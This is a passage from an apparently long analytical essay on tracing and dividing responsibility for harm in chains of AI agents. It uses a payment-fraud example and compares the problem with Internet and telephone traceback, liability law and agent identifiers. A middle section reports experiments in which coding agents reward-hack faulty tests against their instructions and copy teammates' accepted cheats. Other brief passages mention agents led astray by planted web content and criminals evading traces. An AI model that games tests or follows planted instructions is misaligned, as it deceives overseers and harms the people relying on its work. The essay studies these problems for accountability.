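One remedy is to change the comparison. Ferey and Dehez calculate what would have happened if some of the parties had not acted wrongfully, instead of removing them altogether. P had no duty to check, so it would have paid even if it had behaved perfectly, and its share falls to zero. The result for the others depends on what the research agents should have done:

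| Comparison | A | P | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any act that would have prevented the loss | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Proper conduct, if R1 and R2 should have verified the web page | 2/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Proper conduct, if only A had a duty to check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern offer another remedy, the degree of blame. This is the agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose one payment order in 1,000 contains false details. P's degree of blame for paying an ordinary-looking order is then 0.001, even though its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1.

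By the same calculation, A might also have little blame if it had little reason to suspect the details. But Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may consider what somebody should have known. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, without checking the patient's blood pressure. The doctor would have learned of the danger by checking, just as A would have learned that the details were false by calling the supplier. A's degree of blame is 1 if it is judged by what it should have known.

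The formula still does not establish the duty to check. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, both of which matter to moral judgement.

### When a replay gives different results each time

In the example so far, the same inputs always lead to the same outcome. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent's act may make harm more likely without guaranteeing it.

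Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator restarts the chain at the point where P receives A's order. In 100 replays, P gets the order as A wrote it. In another 100, P gets a corrected version that tells it to wait until the supplier confirms the new details. With the original order, the fraudster receives the money in 62 replays, and P queries the payment in the other 38. With the corrected order, the fraudster receives the money in 8 replays, because P ignores the instruction to wait and pays anyway.

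The difference is 54 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) = 0.056,

or about 5.6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 43 to 65 points, so A's order clearly made the loss more likely. A single replay would have been much weaker evidence. The loss disappears 38% of the time even if nobody corrects anything, so a method that tries each correction once, as AgenTracer does, can easily blame a harmless step.

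These figures describe the chain in general, but the supplier wants to know about one payment. Given that A sent the bad order and the money was lost, how likely is it that a correct order would have saved it? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. Under certain conditions, it equals

1 − 8/62 = 87%.

One condition is no confounding, which means that only the order makes the two sets of replays differ. An investigator can meet this condition by running both sets in the same way. The other is monotonicity, which means that correcting the order never causes a loss that the original order would have avoided. This could fail if the original's odd wording made P suspicious and the corrected version did not. Without monotonicity, 87% is only a lower bound, and the true figure could be as high as 100%. With 100 replays of each kind, the 95%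 confidence interval for the 87% runs from about 74% to 93%.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider a different case, where the outcome is still random after every cause is known. P's actual choice then gives no information about what it would have chosen with a different order. If there are also no hidden factors, the probability of necessity is the share of corrected replays that end safely, which is 92%.

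The two answers are close here, but they can differ widely. If the corrected order had still led to a loss in 50 of 100 replays, Tian and Pearl's formula would give 19% and Watson and Beckers' 50%. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required that an exposure more than double the risk, which ensures a probability above 50% that it caused the harm if there is no confounding. The original order easily meets that requirement with 62 losses against 8, but would not with 62 against 50.

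### What replays cost

Small effects take many replays to detect. An investigator would need about 1,500 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the loss rate from 62% to 57%. The number of versions can also grow quickly as agents are added. To calculate Shapley values for four agents, an investigator may have to test 16 combinations, or 1,600 runs at 100 replays each, and with ten agents there are 1,024 combinations.

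*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing one agent at a time identified the most important agents just as well as methods that test many combinations, at about 8% to 45% of the cost. But the goal there was to find bottlenecks, agents that the system can't do without. The same method gives R1 and R2 a score of zero, so an investigator who uses it should also test together any agents that supplied the same information.

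Asking a language model what would have happened is an unreliable substitute for replaying the run. Lu and colleagues tried it on PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft. The model's predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the remaining agents failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) aims to work out contributions from the recorded run, without reruns, but a record alone can't show what P would have done with a different order.

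A replay also has to reproduce the original chain. If the vendor has withdrawn the model behind P, a test with its successor tests a different agent. The fraudster may have changed the web page. A stored copy restores what R1 read, but not the other pages R1 might visit in a new run. The investigator has to simulate the bank and guess how the supplier would have answered a call. In the payment example, three companies would also have to provide their agents for the test, including the accounting firm, which has the most to lose from the result.

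### When one agent copies another's misconduct

A test that holds the other agents' behaviour fixed misses an agent that causes harm by changing how the others behave. Vaid (2026) measured this kind of influence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Its instructions told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task, and forbade cheating, or "reward hacking", by writing special code to get past the test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' code, in which the system had automatically labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated,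 compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the influence, because some problems are easier to cheat on, and agents working on them are more likely both to see a cheat and to write one. The experiments with planted records avoid this. Vaid gave agents the same problems with either no accepted cheat or one accepted cheat in the file:

| Model | Cheated with none in the file | Cheated with one in the file | 1 − (none/one) |
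|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

The last column applies Tian and Pearl's formula to Vaid's results. If seeing an example of cheating never discourages an agent from cheating, the column gives the probability that an imitator would have been honest without the example. The example made GPT-5.6 Luna almost certain to cheat, but this probability is only slightly more than half, so nearly half of the imitators would have cheated anyway.

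Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Differences between the two problems used may explain part of this gap, because none of the 3,055 agents working on one of them cheated.

Cheats still influenced other agents after being caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

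The results don't excuse the imitators, since each of them had the rule in its instructions. Obeying the rule was also possible, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An imitator's cheat and the example it copied can both cause the same harm. To detect the example's influence, an investigator has to remove the example and rerun the later agents, because replaying their recorded outputs would preserve the cheating.

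Some of the fault may lie with whoever designed the system. When their instructions said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone with no cheat to copy cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team file cheated. The evidence covers only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is uncertain how often an accounts agent would copy another agent's skipped check.

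### Fault among the planter, developer, operator and user

If the Shapley calculation includes the fraudster who planted the false details, the fraudster, A and P each get 3/10 of the loss, and R1 and R2 each get 1/20. The person who planned the theft then has the same share as the agent that carried out a payment order. Dividing a loss fairly therefore requires judging fault as well as cause.

Under the Restatement, a court divides a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted Shapley value matches this procedure. Suppose the fraudster has vanished and a court has to divide the loss among the buyer, the accounting firm and the payment company. Each was necessary for the loss, so by causation alone they would each pay a third, and their final shares depend only on the weights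 the court gives their fault. If those weights are 1, 4 and 0, the buyer pays 8,000 dollars, the accounting firm 32,000 and the payment company nothing.

Whoever planted the false bank details is the easiest to blame because they intended the loss. But a deliberate crime does not usually excuse someone whose job was to guard against it, and checking for false details was A's job. In many places, a victim can also legally recover the whole loss from one responsible party, which can then claim contributions from the others. The victim may need to do this if the person who planted the details has disappeared.

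A developer (a company that makes the model or the agent software) may be liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. Under product liability, it can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. An accounts agent that accepts new bank details without checking them would be easier to call defective than the general-purpose model it runs on, whose maker may not know that anyone uses it for payments.

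The operator chooses the agent, writes its instructions and decides what it may do unsupervised. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Some people would go further and make even careful operators pay, because operators profit from the agent and can insure against its mistakes. Others object that this punishes careful and careless operators alike, and that blame should depend on what somebody knew and could control.

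A user who asks an agent to pay a bill usually knows little about the chain behind the agent and has the least control over it. Users may still be at fault if they ignore a warning or tell the agent to skip a check. The buyer in the payment example is both a client of the accounting firm and the operator of R1 and R2, so a court would have to consider both roles.

The "problem of many hands" is philosophers' name for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. Chains of agents make this problem worse. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that agents can do harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of which is harmful alone. The agent can't pay damages, and the developer can say it didn't foresee the chain, the operator can say its agent followed instructions, and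 the user can say the details were someone else's responsibility.

One reply is that an agent is not excused just because others also contributed. The two campers are both liable, although each could truthfully say that the lodge would have burned down anyway. Adding participants also does not always reduce each one's responsibility. With 1,000 research agents, each research agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/1,000, but A's would still be 1.

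Another reply is that people can be responsible for how they set up the chain. If nobody had the job of checking bank details, the companies that arranged for agents to move money without a check may be at fault. They need not have foreseen this particular web page, because payment fraud of this kind is common.

This reply is weaker when nobody arranged the chain. If A had found P through a public directory of agents a moment before the payment, no person would have chosen to pair them or decided which one should check the details. The law could make each operator responsible for checking what its agent acts on, but P would then have to repeat checks that A had already made. It could instead let P rely on A, in which case the supplier's claim would depend on whether anyone can find A's operator and that operator can pay.

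## Why traceback was rarely deployed, and what differs for agents

A victim who wants compensation needs an operator's name, and usually can't get it unless other companies keep records and hand them over. Internet companies rarely kept and shared such records for packets. By 2001 researchers had several workable ways to trace packets, but most of this work never got beyond papers, drafts and prototypes.

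Traceback messages, which routers would send separately from the packets they describe, came closest to becoming a standard. The IETF set up a working group for them in 2000. According to IETF's *Concluded WG ICMP Traceback (itrace)*, the group planned to submit a proposed standard in January 2001. Its charter listed several problems to solve first, including users' privacy, the authentication of messages, and some providers' wish to keep their network layouts secret. Bellovin and colleagues last updated their draft on February 19, 2003. They acknowledged that attackers might make the tool useless by flooding a victim with fake traceback messages, and that this problem needed more work. The draft expired, and the group closed without a standard. The IETF also held a session on hash-based records like SPIE's, described in its *Concluded WG IP Path Tracing (ippt)*, but that led to no standard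 either.

### Why networks didn't adopt traceback

Packet marking can damage other traffic, which is a good reason to reject it. That doesn't explain why networks also didn't adopt traceback messages or SPIE, which leave packets unchanged.

Networks were also reluctant to let outsiders trace traffic through their routers. In *Ping flooding (fwd)*, an early exchange on a mailing list for network operators, one participant predicted that providers would never let each other do this. Another asked why not, since telephone companies seemed to manage it, and suggested that a trusted body could make the requests. Someone also asked what incentive or penalty would make providers cooperate. Deterministic marking reveals only where a packet entered a network, and it didn't spread either, so secrecy alone can't explain why traceback was rarely deployed.

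Weak incentives help explain why traceback was rarely deployed. A network that marks or logs packets mostly helps other networks' customers, because attacks on its own customers usually start elsewhere. *AS-Based Accountability as a Cost-effective DDoS Defense*, by Simon, Agarwal and Maltz, argues that methods of identifying a packet's source bring little benefit until every network uses them, since attackers can work from the networks that don't. Linux Today's *Denial-of-service threat gets IETF's attention*, a summary of a report on the working group's launch, had already mentioned that traceback messages would become effective only after installation.

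Victims could protect themselves without waiting for anyone else. They bought more network capacity than they normally needed, or paid their Internet provider to filter out attack traffic. Using prices from around 2005, Simon and colleagues estimated that filtering by the provider cost about 338 dollars a year for each megabit per second of attack traffic. Extra capacity with the victim's own filtering equipment cost about 580 dollars a year, plus 190 dollars at the start. An attack by 50,000 home computers, each sending 128 kilobits per second, would total 6,400 megabits per second. Defending against it for three years would cost one organisation between 6.5 and 12 million dollars.

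They compared this with a system of their own, in which providers would block traffic with false source addresses and a victim could ask the sender's provider to stop an attack. They had no cost figures for such a system, so they used the cost of two upgrades to American mobile networks, one of which let customers keep their numbers when they changed company. The total was 63 to 231 million dollars. Even at the highest estimate, the system would be cheaper than the usual defences if 36 organisations needed protection. The calculation seems to contain an error, because its results imply 50.8 million broadband subscriptions, while the text gives 55.8 million. With the larger number, the break-even point is about 39 organisations.

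These estimates are rough and leave out the cost of updating software on users' computers. But Simon and colleagues believed that far more than 36 companies wanted this protection, so the total cost is a weak explanation for why nobody built such a system. A better explanation is that the providers that would have to do the work mostly served the owners of infected home computers, while the savings would go to large companies that used other providers. Simon and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought competition would push the large companies' providers to subsidise the work. That hasn't happened on anything like the scale they expected.

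Even a perfect trace was often of little use to the victim. Bellovin, the first author of the traceback draft, made this point to network operators the day after an earlier version came out. He asked them to suppose they knew for certain that "750 zombies are attacking you", and then asked, "What do you do with that information?" A zombie is a computer that an attacker controls without its owner's knowledge. Simon and colleagues calculate that 4,000 zombies could fill a large website's connection, and an attacker could reportedly rent that many for 400 dollars. The victim can't contact thousands of owners while its site is down.

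Bellovin's objection deserves a lot of weight because it applies to every traceback scheme and he had good reason to want traceback to succeed. The objection is weaker for police, who might learn who controls a botnet by examining one infected machine. But the police didn't run the routers, and the companies that did had little to gain from deploying traceback.

### Address filtering, a simpler alternative

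An Internet provider knows which addresses it has given each customer, so it can drop any packet that a customer sends with a different source address. If every provider did this, victims could trust source addresses and would have much less need for traceback. This filtering also works with existing equipment and leaves legitimate packets unchanged.

The share of networks that let false addresses out has hardly changed in more than a decade. Internet Society (2013) published an estimate of about 25%. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 did not filter them. In the latest year of tests in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, 202 of 777 networks, or 26%, let at least some through. Volunteers run these tests for CAIDA, a research centre that measures the Internet, so the networks are not a random sample.

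*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse figure. In January, 86% of the 2,648 networks tested over IPv4 showed no filtering of outgoing packets. But one of the study's methods can detect only networks that fail to filter, so this figure is far too high for the Internet as a whole. The study also found that filters are often coarse. In about two thirds of cases, a computer could still use any address in a block of 256 to 65,536. With such a filter, a victim may be able to identify the network an attack came from, but not the customer responsible.

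Public pressure has had some effect. CAIDA sends network operators a monthly list of networks that let out packets with false source addresses. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), which covers the United States and Canada, lists six networks that appear to have fixed the problem that month.

Filtering outgoing packets mainly protects other networks, so its slow progress fits the explanation that the companies that pay for it get little of the benefit. But many operators also neglect filtering that would protect their own networks, such as blocking incoming packets with forged source addresses from inside the network. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this filtering in 67% of about 38,000 IPv4 networks, and consistent filtering in only 4%. *Martians Among Us* (2025) reports a rise in the number of networks that carry packets with private or reserved source addresses, which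 should not appear on the public Internet. Poor incentives can't fully explain these failures. Some operators probably don't know about the problem or don't think fixing it is worth the trouble.

### Clue: tracing without a public identifier

Privacy was another obstacle. In early 1999, the chip maker Intel announced that its new Pentium processors would have a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups objected, and Intel abandoned the plan in April 2000. Researchers later built a prototype called Clue to test whether investigators could trace a computer without giving everyone else a way to track it. It uses a method called group signatures:

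1. **Give each computer a key.** The manufacturer treats the computers it sells as a group, and stores a different secret key in tamper-resistant hardware in each one.
2. **Sign every packet.** The signature covers the packet's contents and the time. Outsiders can't tell whether two signatures came from the same computer.
3. **Check the signature.** Anyone can use the group's public key to confirm that some computer in the group signed the packet, but not which one.
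4. **Identify the computer.** With legal authority, investigators can have the manufacturer use a master key to find out which computer signed, even months later.

Without the public check, an attacker could attach random data instead of a signature, and nobody would notice until investigators tried to trace the packet.

At first, Clue took 29 milliseconds to check one packet, which limited a connection to about 0.33 megabits per second. The speed rose to 17.5 megabits per second on a connection with a 20-millisecond round trip once the sender prepared most of each signature in advance and the receiver checked many packets together. With a more typical round trip of 80 milliseconds, Clue reached 9.6 megabits per second, and the same software without signatures was at most 1.2 times as fast. The signature and its extra data took up 223 bytes of a 1,500-byte packet, or about 15%.

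The researchers didn't fully test how to cancel stolen keys. Signatures also fail if a device along the route rewrites the packet's addresses, as many home routers do. And Clue identifies only the computer that sent a packet, but somebody else may have hijacked that computer.

Clue protects users' anonymity from strangers but not from whoever holds the master key. The manufacturer could split that key between organisations with opposing interests, such as the US Department of Justice and the American Civil Liberties Union, so that both would have to approve a trace. Splitting the key is a much better compromise than a public serial number. But network operators had shown little interest in tracing methods that took fewer resources than Clue, so solving the privacy problem would probably not have been enough to get it deployed.

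### Telephone companies have to answer

American telephone companies do trace calls across company borders. A scammer can make a false number appear on the victim's screen, and the call may then pass through half a dozen or more companies. Each of them knows only which company handed it the call. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which gave formal status to a tracing system that the industry had started voluntarily. FCC (2025), a report to Congress by the US communications regulator, describes how it works:

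1. A bank, a call-screening company, a telephone company or an enforcement agency reports a suspicious call to the Industry Traceback Group.
2. The group asks the company that delivered the call where it came from. That company looks up the answer in its records and enters it in an online system.
3. The group asks the next company the same question, and continues until it finds the company where the call started or reaches a dead end.
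4. It may pass the results to regulators, prosecutors or other enforcement agencies.

Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for every company on the path. Since January 2024, companies have had to answer trace requests within 24 hours. *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* (2025), given to Congress, reports that traces now take hours or days instead of months, and that the group had carried out more than 20,000 of them.

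| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
| Telephone companies new to the group | 270 | 275 |
| Completed traces after which the caller's company warned the caller or cut them off | 84% | 69% |

Bercu, who runs the group, calls the TRACED Act a success and reports that robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission have fallen by more than 70%. But companies also began blocking more calls and checking caller numbers over this period, so traceback can't be credited with the whole drop. Bercu also acknowledges that fraud losses rose by 25% to 30% in the latest year, as criminals moved from mass robocalls to live calls aimed at particular people.

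Some criminals also evade traceback by setting up a shell company, using it to put calls onto the network, and abandoning it when a trace reaches it. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a software vendor's summary of the group's findings, reports 30 or more new companies a month. Telephone companies sign many calls to confirm that the caller may use the number shown, but the summary also reports about 75 traces in which the number was false even though a company had given the call the highest level of assurance. In 2024, Lingo Telecom gave that assurance to robocalls that showed a false number and used an AI-generated voice to mislead voters before the New Hampshire primary. The FCC took action against Lingo, and the company settled.

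Telephone companies had many of the same reasons as Internet providers to refuse traceback requests. Answering takes time, mostly helps other companies' customers and reveals something about their business. The legal duty to answer probably explains much of why telephone companies cooperated anyway, since regulators can direct other companies to stop accepting calls from one that keeps sending illegal traffic. Tracing calls was also easier, because telephone companies already kept call records for billing and a call normally has one caller, whereas a flood of Internet traffic may come from thousands of computers.

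### How agents compare

The technical obstacle mostly disappears with agents, because they can attach signed records at little cost. Even Clue's 30 milliseconds would hardly matter.

The mismatch between who pays for tracing and who benefits is smaller for agents than for routers, but it remains. A router's owner gains little from recording other people's packets, while an agent's operator can use its own logs to find and correct mistakes. Vendors already link model calls to accounts for billing, and many keep the text for a while to detect abuse, so much of the cost of tracing is money they would spend anyway. They would also have to search the logs, check who is asking, and tell customers that outsiders may get information about them.

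Some operators would also benefit from not being traceable. In the payment example, the accounting firm's agent A skipped a check, and a complete trace could make the firm liable for most of the 40,000 dollars. Without a trace, the supplier might never learn that the firm was involved. A firm that keeps full records is also easier to sue than a competitor that doesn't. Router owners had less reason to avoid tracing, since nobody was likely to sue a network for forwarding an attack. But good records can clear an honest operator, and customers may insist on them, as the buyer could in its contract with the accounting firm.

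Partial deployment is more useful for agents than it was for traceback. Traceback needed tens of thousands of networks to cooperate, but a few vendors host most of the strongest models, so a search at these companies alone would cover many agents. Their customers are also more likely to be honest businesses than the owners of a botnet's machines are to be willing attackers, so the search could help trace harm caused by ordinary negligence even if criminals avoided it.

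Criminals can avoid tracing fairly easily by running an open-weight model on their own machines, where no vendor logs the calls. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that the best of these models trail the best closed ones by about three months. An attacker who uses one therefore gives up little capability. Large models need expensive hardware, and an attacker who rents it has an account with a cloud company. But that company might know only who rented the machines, not what the agent read or wrote.

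Recipients could treat untraceable agents with more suspicion. Simon and colleagues proposed something similar for packets. Networks that could identify their customers would label traffic from networks that couldn't, and a server under attack would drop the labelled packets first. The payment company's agent P could accept an order that came with complete signed records and phone the supplier about one that didn't. Each company that did this would get some protection without waiting for the others. Honest operators would also have a reason to provide signed records, since their payments would go through faster. But a fraudster with a shell company could get signed records too, so P would still need to check unusual orders.

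Secrecy is a bigger problem for agents than it was for routers. A packet's path reveals something about a network's layout, but an agent's logs may contain business plans, medical questions or a client's bank details. One partial solution is to copy telephone traceback, in which each company reveals only where a call came from, not what anyone said. P's operator could tell investigators that the order came from A, and the accounting firm could then identify R1 and R2 as A's sources. Investigators would need the text only after finding the relevant records. Such a trace can't show which source A relied on, though, so it may still implicate an agent that had nothing to do with the false details.

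When an attacker hijacks somebody else's agent, traceback has the same problem as it does with botnets, because the trace leads to an operator who is also a victim. But Bellovin's question has a better answer for agents, because the vendor can suspend hundreds of accounts from one place, and the agent's log may contain the text that hijacked it, which gives investigators a further lead. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but once the trail led to OpenAI, there was only one company to deal with.

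Companies may also prefer to spend their money on defences, as the victims of floods did. For P's operator, telephoning every supplier whose bank details have changed is probably cheaper and more useful than helping to build a tracing system. But such checks don't help someone who has already lost money. A flooded website recovers when the flood ends, whereas an unpaid supplier has a lasting reason to find out who was responsible. That should create more demand for tracing than floods did, although the supplier has no power over the companies that hold the records.

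### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay loans, to record events automatically. The companies that provide and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them. An agent that processes supplier invoices would not normally count as high-risk, so this rule probably wouldn't cover anything in the payment example. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for most uses.

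The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them. This is the closest it comes to giving an outsider a right to answers. But to use this right, a person has to know which organisation made the decision, and a victim of an unknown agent doesn't.

Two American state laws require developers of the most powerful models to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours from developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws address severe dangers. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or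 more than a billion dollars in damage. A stolen payment of 40,000 dollars is far below that threshold. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face intrusion would count, since some incidents qualify because a model deceived its developer.

These three laws require some companies to keep logs or report certain incidents to the government, but none requires a vendor or operator to answer a victim's request to trace an agent. The supplier would still have to persuade the police to investigate or seek a court order against each company in turn. Telephone traces worked roughly this way before the industry had its own system.

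A similar duty for agents could require operators and vendors to tell an authorised body, within a day, which company's agent sent them a particular message. It would need additional rules for messages with several sources, because a telephone call has only one previous company at each step. It would also need a penalty that works on foreign companies. A regulator can cut a telephone company off from the American network, but agents communicate over the open Internet. The nearest equivalent might be to bar payment companies from accepting orders from operators that refuse to answer.

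How long companies keep records matters as much as who has to answer. The supplier may not notice the missing payment until after the vendor has deleted the text, usually at 30 days. Keeping all text for longer would expose more private conversations to thieves, employees and governments. A compromise is to delete the text on schedule but keep, for a year or more, a small record of the account, the time, the previous sender and a keyed hash of the message. The hash needs a key because anyone could recover a bank account number from an ordinary hash by trying every possibility. These records could confirm that a particular message passed through an account, but they couldn't support a search for semantic canaries or show why the agent acted as it did.

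### Should agents carry identifiers?

A trace would be much easier if the agent carried an identifier from the start. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving one to each running instance of an AI system and making information about the system available to people who deal with it, which could include safety certifications and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues think identifiers make most sense where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example when it handles money or contacts people. Some of the 2026 drafts on agent authentication would provide part of what this proposal needs by giving each agent its own identifier and cryptographic key.

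If a scammer's agent messages the pensioner, an identifier could replace the canary search. Investigators would ask the company that issued it which account it belongs to. P could check whether an order came from the accounting firm's usual agent or from an unknown one. A victim could also report a malfunctioning agent to someone who can stop it, which may be more urgent than finding out whom to blame.

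The main objection is that an agent's identifier can become a way to track its user. If an assistant shows the same identifier when it helps someone book a doctor, join a union and buy a book, the three organisations could combine their records. Clue shows that this is avoidable. An agent could use a group signature, or a different identifier for each organisation, so that only the issuer could link the transactions. But the organisations might still recognise the user from a name, a delivery address or a payment card.

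This solution leaves a lot of power with the issuer. As with canaries, a government could abuse this power, for example to identify everyone whose agent had contacted a newspaper. Splitting the master key between two independent organisations would give little protection unless they can refuse the government's demands. The issuer could also publish how many traces it does and tell users after tracing them, but a government could forbid this too. For people in real danger, the only reliable protection may be the freedom to use an agent with no identifier.

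Another objection is that criminals will steal identifiers, get them through shell companies, or operate without them. Experience with telephone calls suggests that many will. Identifiers can still be useful, since telephone traces led to a warning or a disconnection in most completed cases. But a valid identifier should count only as evidence of who vouched for an agent, not as evidence that the agent is honest.

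If most websites began to reject agents without identifiers, a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. People who run open-weight models at home for privacy would lose access to ordinary services, and small developers might have to pay a large vendor to vouch for them. A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Banks, whose customers already have to identify themselves, could require identifiers from agents that move money, while websites let agents read public pages anonymously. This rule would have covered A and P, but not R1 and R2, which only read a web page and wrote summaries. Investigators would still need the buyer's records to trace the false details back to that page.
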